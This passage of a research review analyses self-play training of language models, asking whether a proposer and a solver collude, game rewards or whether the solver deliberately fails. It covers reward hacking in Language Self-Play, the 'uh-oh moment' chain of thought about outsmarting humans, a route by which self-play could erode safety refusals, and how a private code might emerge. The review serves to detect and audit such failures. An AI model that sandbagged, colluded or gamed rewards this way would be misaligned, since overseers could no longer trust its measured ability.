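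The two solvers rewarded for correctness failed for a different reason, according to the researchers. Programs with unpredictable outputs filled their training pool, so the reward gave them little to learn from. That explains why they stopped learning, but uninformative rewards should leave accuracy roughly where it was, and theirs fell from 0.14 to near zero. The proposer's updates may have damaged the solver through the shared weights, or the model may have stopped formatting its answers properly. Training with separate weights would test the first explanation, and counting format errors would test the second.

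### Whether this was collusion

Unlike Absolute Zero's rule, this proposer's formula gives a reward of 1 when every attempt fails. So when the solver was rewarded for agreement and Python's output determined the proposer's reward, near-zero accuracy should have given the proposer a reward close to 1. Both roles would have been near their maximum reward at the same time. This is an inference, because the researchers measured accuracy on tasks from the whole pool, while the proposer's reward depends only on its newest tasks.

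The other agreement run is harder to judge. A proposer scored against its own claimed answer earns 1 if the solver agrees on a different answer and 0 if the solver agrees on the claimed one, whatever the program returns.

If all the solver's attempts and all the proposals earned the maximum reward of 1, training would have trouble leaving that state because GRPO would give both roles an advantage of zero. The only remaining training signal would come from a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

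This outcome fits this report's definition of collusion, which includes cases where both roles raise their rewards together while the task goes unlearned. But the cause appears to be two separate failures, since neither role gave up anything for the other. The solver settled on wrong answers because it was rewarded for any agreement, though agreeing on the right answers would have earned it just as much. The proposer was rewarded for total failure, whatever the cause.

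A further run could check this by giving the proposer a constant reward. If the roles were colluding, the solver would settle on the right answer more often, because wrong answers would no longer increase the proposer's reward. If the two roles were failing separately, the solver would be about as likely to settle on a wrong answer as before, provided the mix of tasks stayed similar.

Changing either the proposer's or the solver's reward would also end the joint reward. A solver rewarded for correct answers would lose that reward when its accuracy collapsed. Under Absolute Zero's rule, the proposer would get no reward for tasks the solver never solves, although the solver could still get stuck on wrong answers.

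### Why the gate mattered

When the solver was rewarded for agreement among its attempts and there was no gate, the Python run collapsed faster if the proposer's reward used the true output. The researchers call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the proposer writing cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts agree more easily. But elsewhere they argue that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, and it is hard to see how both can be the main cause.

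Another possible explanation is that a proposer scored against its own claim can earn its full reward by claiming a wrong output, without changing the programs it writes. It would then have less incentive to shift the training pool in any direction, so the solver might collapse more slowly.

The paradox may also be a chance result, since the paper reports only one result per configuration. Both Python runs ended near zero and differed only in how quickly they got there. In the artificial language, the order was reversed at the end, when the proposer scored against the true output was at 0.38 and the other proposer was at 0.18.

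The researchers used the language suggested earlier for a positive control to rule out simpler explanations for the collapse. Its outputs are never ambiguous, and the model had not seen it in its original training. Both solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse without the gate, so ambiguous Python outputs can't be the whole cause. The pool could still contain bad tasks, though, such as expressions that divide by zero.

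The solvers rewarded for correctness stayed near their starting accuracy in this language. With 150 test expressions, a score near one half has a standard error of about 0.04, so the falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are too large to be sampling noise in the test. The gains with the gate on are less certain, since each is smaller than two standard errors.

The researchers then let through a fraction ε of the Python programs that failed the gate. They rewarded the solver for agreement and scored the proposer against its own claims. At ε = 0.05, the difference between reward and accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate tasks of the same kind barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy on those separate tasks was still 0.651 at ε = 0.20, then fell to 0.004 at ε = 0.40.

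A broader average over several kinds of task would have hidden that collapse. At ε = 0.40, the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, even though the model had lost the skill it was practising.

The share of bad tasks in the pool can be much higher or lower than ε, because it depends on how often the proposer fails. At ε = 0.40, bad programs make up 29% of new tasks if half of all proposals fail the gate, and 78% if nine in ten do. The threshold in this experiment is therefore not a safe limit for other systems.

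The paper compares its result with a theorem that says learning on a fixed set of tasks should still work with a noisy checker at any ε below 1. The researchers suggest that self-play is more fragile because bad tasks also change what the proposer writes next. The comparison is loose, since the theorem concerns errors in checking answers and this solver was rewarded for agreement.

Another run kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then let through 5% of failing programs. Its accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run that stayed strict. But letting through 5% from the start had done almost no harm. Either late leaks are worse or runs with similar settings vary a lot. If they vary a lot, the differences in speed behind the paradox mean even less.

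Healthy runs also stopped improving. With the strict gate, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool late in training. The run with both rewards based on Python's output learned quickly until about step 160, improved more slowly on stored tasks until about step 440, and then stalled. The researchers attribute the stall to a lack of useful new tasks, though an auditor might suspect the solver of holding back.

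### Rewards that don't require a right answer

A flawed reward also caused some of the trouble in *Language Self-Play*, where the competitive game sometimes degenerated into nonsense. Kuba and colleagues scored responses with a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. With one such model, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when code clearly didn't help. This raised the Solver's reward and lowered the Challenger's by the same amount. Because the two roles couldn't both gain, the Solver was gaming its own reward rather than colluding with the Challenger.

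A proposer rewarded for low scores also has an incentive to set impossible tasks. The Challenger's published prompts suggest that this may have happened, though three prompts can't establish a trend. After 500 iterations, the prompt was about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it was for a working submarine that used a single 12-litre scuba tank, and after 1,500, it was for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. The Solver's answer to the submarine prompt included a warning that the task might be impossible, but still gave a design. It put the pressure at 100 metres at about 1,000 times that at the surface, when the correct figure is about 11 times. A score based on preference may not penalise such an error.

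The quality score that Kuba and colleagues added to both rewards stopped the nonsense, but it also let the two roles gain together by writing whatever the frozen scoring model rated highly. There is no sign that they did so at the expense of quality. Both versions of the training started from a model already trained on a fixed set of instructions. The version with the quality score raised that model's win rate against the original model from 40.9% to 43.1%, while the purely competitive version lowered it to 40.0%. (Ties are possible, so the original model would win only about a third of comparisons with itself.) A different model judged these comparisons, so shared gaming of the quality score is a less likely explanation for the gain.

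*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) trains a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic and algebra without the true answers. Given only a topic, the same model proposes and solves the questions. The solver makes four attempts at each question, and every attempt that matches the most common answer earns a reward of 1. The proposer earns 1 unless the four answers are all the same or all different.

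| The four answers | Solver's average reward | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1 | 0 |
| Three the same | 0.75 | 1 |
| Two the same | 0.50 | 1 |
| All different | 0.25 | 0 |

The last row follows the description in the text. The printed equation would give the proposer a reward of 1 in that case, because it withholds the reward only if no answer matches the most common one, which can't happen. A system built from the printed equation would therefore reward questions that produce four unrelated answers.

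The combined reward is highest when three of the four answers agree, even if all three are wrong. But when each role is credited only with its own reward, the model doesn't stay there. The solver gains by making the fourth answer match too, which reduces the proposer's reward to zero, so the two roles conflict. In *Survive or Collapse*, the solver could be rewarded for agreement among its answers and the proposer for the solver being wrong. Both roles are then rewarded when the solver's answers all agree on a wrong answer.

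Majority voting didn't cause a visible collapse in these experiments.

| Training | Multiplication | Linear equations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.791 | 0.440 |
| Solver rewarded only for format | 0.826 | 0.553 |
| Majority vote, proposer never updated | 0.934 | 0.563 |
| Majority vote, proposer updated every 5 steps | 0.948 | 0.600 |

Learning the answer format seems to account for about 70% of the gain on linear equations, but only about 22% on multiplication. The model could already solve most of the multiplication problems, so the majority answer was probably right often enough to be a useful label.

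However, the results would not reveal a late collapse, because Chen and colleagues trained for only 100 steps and reported each run's best test accuracy, which hides any later decline. In *Survive or Collapse*, the difference between reward and accuracy took about 200 steps to peak.

Chen and colleagues warn that their method cannot correct a wrong answer that the model consistently gives. One of their published samples shows how an error could become a label. At step 20, the solver calculated 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, truncated 3.69 to 3, and answered 235 instead of about 235.69.

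On programming tasks, the proposer writes five tests, and the solver's reward is the fraction its program passes. The proposer earns 1 if the program passes some of the tests but not all. If one test is wrong, a perfect program passes only the other four, so the solver earns 0.8 and the proposer earns 1. Both can keep earning these rewards without either deliberately underperforming. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no safeguard to ensure the generated questions are reasonable. Programming scores still rose from 0.320 to 0.391, so faulty tests didn't prevent learning, at least in a short run.

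### The "uh-oh moment"

Zhao and colleagues report several worrying chains of thought from an Absolute Zero run with Llama-3.1-8B. The one they publish, from step 132, contains a plan for a ridiculously convoluted function, with the stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this the "uh-oh moment" and present it as a reason for human oversight.

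The text reads like a proposer's plan, though the paper doesn't label the role. Much of the passage dramatizes the proposer's prompt, which calls for programs whose output is difficult to predict and describes the task as an I.Q. test. The passage is poor evidence of collusion because the plan is to defeat whoever attempts the task, and it mentions neither a reward for failure nor that the solver is the same model.

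Zhao and colleagues describe the rewards for setting and solving tasks as mildly adversarial, because one often falls when the other rises. This pattern follows largely from the reward formula, and it would look the same if the solver were failing on purpose.

The measurements of the tasks are more useful. During training, the programs became more complex and less like the examples in the prompt, and the answers became more varied. Variety should have fallen if the proposer had been giving answers away by repeating the same few. But the measure of variety seems to cover only program outputs, so it could miss an overused input in tasks where the solver has to find the input.

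### Harder tasks or a solver holding back

Chae and colleagues came closest to distinguishing harder tasks from a solver that had learned to fail. They found that the proposer's tasks grew harder, based on attempts by both the trained model and the original model from before self-play. The original model couldn't have learned to fail through self-play, so if it also does worse on later tasks, those tasks are harder. The trained model also wrote longer answers to harder tasks.

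That comparison doesn't fully rule out deliberate failure. The trained model attempted all the tasks afterward, but the proposer's rewards were based on the solver's attempts at each stage of training, so the comparison would not show failures limited to those earlier attempts. The two models are also closely related, so a hint that relied on associations learned before self-play might help both.

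Another experiment used a proposer reward that peaked when the solver succeeded half the time. If the code had added this reward equally to the solver's own, a solver able to succeed every time would have received more total reward by sometimes failing, even after Absolute Zero's penalty for wrong answers. Validation accuracy fell by only 2%, which a slightly worse choice of tasks could explain. This is consistent with each role being credited only with its own reward, but the evidence is weak because a solver that still fails often has less accuracy to lose.

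The researchers also tested whether self-play had reduced the model's ability to solve outside coding and mathematics problems when given many tries. The trained model did better than the starting model with few tries and slightly worse with many, though the latter difference was not statistically significant. Self-play therefore doesn't seem to have hidden or destroyed much ability on those problems. As with other benchmarks, the proposer would have gained nothing from failures on them.

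The model's outputs became less random during training, and the solver's were less random than the proposer's. The proposer's reward stays high only if the solver gives both right and wrong answers to the same prompt, which is less likely when its outputs are less random. However, an average over all the solver's text is weak evidence about any particular task.

According to a mathematical argument in the paper, Absolute Zero can't learn an answer to which the starting model gave zero probability, so a private code would have to grow out of associations the model already had. In practice, though, a language model gives almost any text some probability, and updating shared weights can change the probability of text the model never sampled. The model could therefore still learn a code that starts from very rare patterns, but it would learn it slowly.

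### When a refusal looks like difficulty

A commenter in an online discussion of Absolute Zero suggested another way for a capable solver to fail, though no published run has shown it. A model with safety training may refuse tasks that involve hacking or whose wording implies harm. If the proposer happened to write such tasks, each refusal would count as a failure, so an easy task would look hard and earn the proposer a reward.

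Training would then teach the solver to stop refusing. The commenter is concerned that this could have wider effects, because training a model to write insecure code can also make it behave badly in unrelated situations.

The incentives make the first part plausible. If the solver refuses in six of eight attempts and succeeds in the other two, the proposer gets a reward of 0.75. The GRPO update that corrects deliberate failure would then train the solver to refuse less often, which removes a safeguard. As refusals became rare, the proposer would get less reward from the old wording and could gain by finding new wording that the solver still refused.

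This would not be collusion, because the solver would be refusing due to its earlier training, not to benefit the proposer. Refusals are probably less likely in Absolute Zero's main runs, which started from base models with little training to refuse. The systems of Kuba and colleagues and Chen and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, which are more likely to refuse. A builder could check for this by counting refusals separately from wrong answers, then giving the solver the same tasks in neutral wording.

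### How much weight the silence can bear

None of these studies set out to detect collusion or deliberate failure. The table lists the most relevant evidence from each.

| Study | Model size | Extent of training | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Survive or Collapse* | 4 billion | Up to 700 steps | Solver's reward compared with true accuracy |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3 to 14 billion | Over 200 steps for the larger models | Complexity and variety of tasks |
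| Kuba and colleagues | 3 billion | At least 1,500 iterations | Sample prompts and responses |
| Chen and colleagues | 3 and 8 billion | 100 steps | Runs with a proposer that never learned |
| Chae and colleagues | 3 and 7 billion | Tasks taken every 25 steps | Starting model's attempts at the same tasks |

*Survive or Collapse* recorded enough data to show that rewards rose while the model failed to learn the task. Comparing reward with accuracy wouldn't detect deliberate failure in a solver rewarded for correct answers, because both would fall together. Detecting deliberate failure requires some measure of how well the solver could do if it tried.

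Suppose each of the five studies had a 20% chance of noticing and reporting deliberate failure if it was present in all of them. All five would miss it about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so the lack of reports would reduce the odds that it was present by a factor of about three. If each had only a 5% chance, all five would miss it 77% of the time, and the lack of reports would be very weak evidence that it was absent. These percentages are invented, and the calculation treats the studies as independent even though Chae and colleagues used Absolute Zero's code. The 5% figure seems closer to the truth, since no study tested the solver in a way designed to reveal hidden ability.

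The lack of reports is also expected under the gradient argument, because these systems use own-role credit, apart from the shared quality score in *Language Self-Play*. Their record therefore can't confirm that pooled credit would teach a solver to fail. Confirming it would take a run that deliberately pools credit, and the searches found none.

The evidence on planned collusion is even weaker. A model would have to work out that some of its attempts determine the proposer's reward, and Absolute Zero's prompts mention a "test subject" but no reward for that subject's failures. The models were also small, and most of the runs were short. Wei and colleagues trained even their 32-billion-parameter model for only 150 steps in their reward comparison.

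The published work includes only partial versions of the tests described earlier. Chae and colleagues used the starting model as a second solver, rather than a separately trained model. Zhao and colleagues removed comments from programs, but had no control set of human-written programs. None of the five studies compared scored attempts with otherwise identical unscored ones, or checked whether a few correct solutions would quickly restore a solver's performance.

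Some of this work wouldn't require a new self-play run, because Zhao and colleagues announced the release of their code, models and logs. An auditor could have one of the released models write new tasks, then run the second-solver, rewording and brief-training tests on those tasks.
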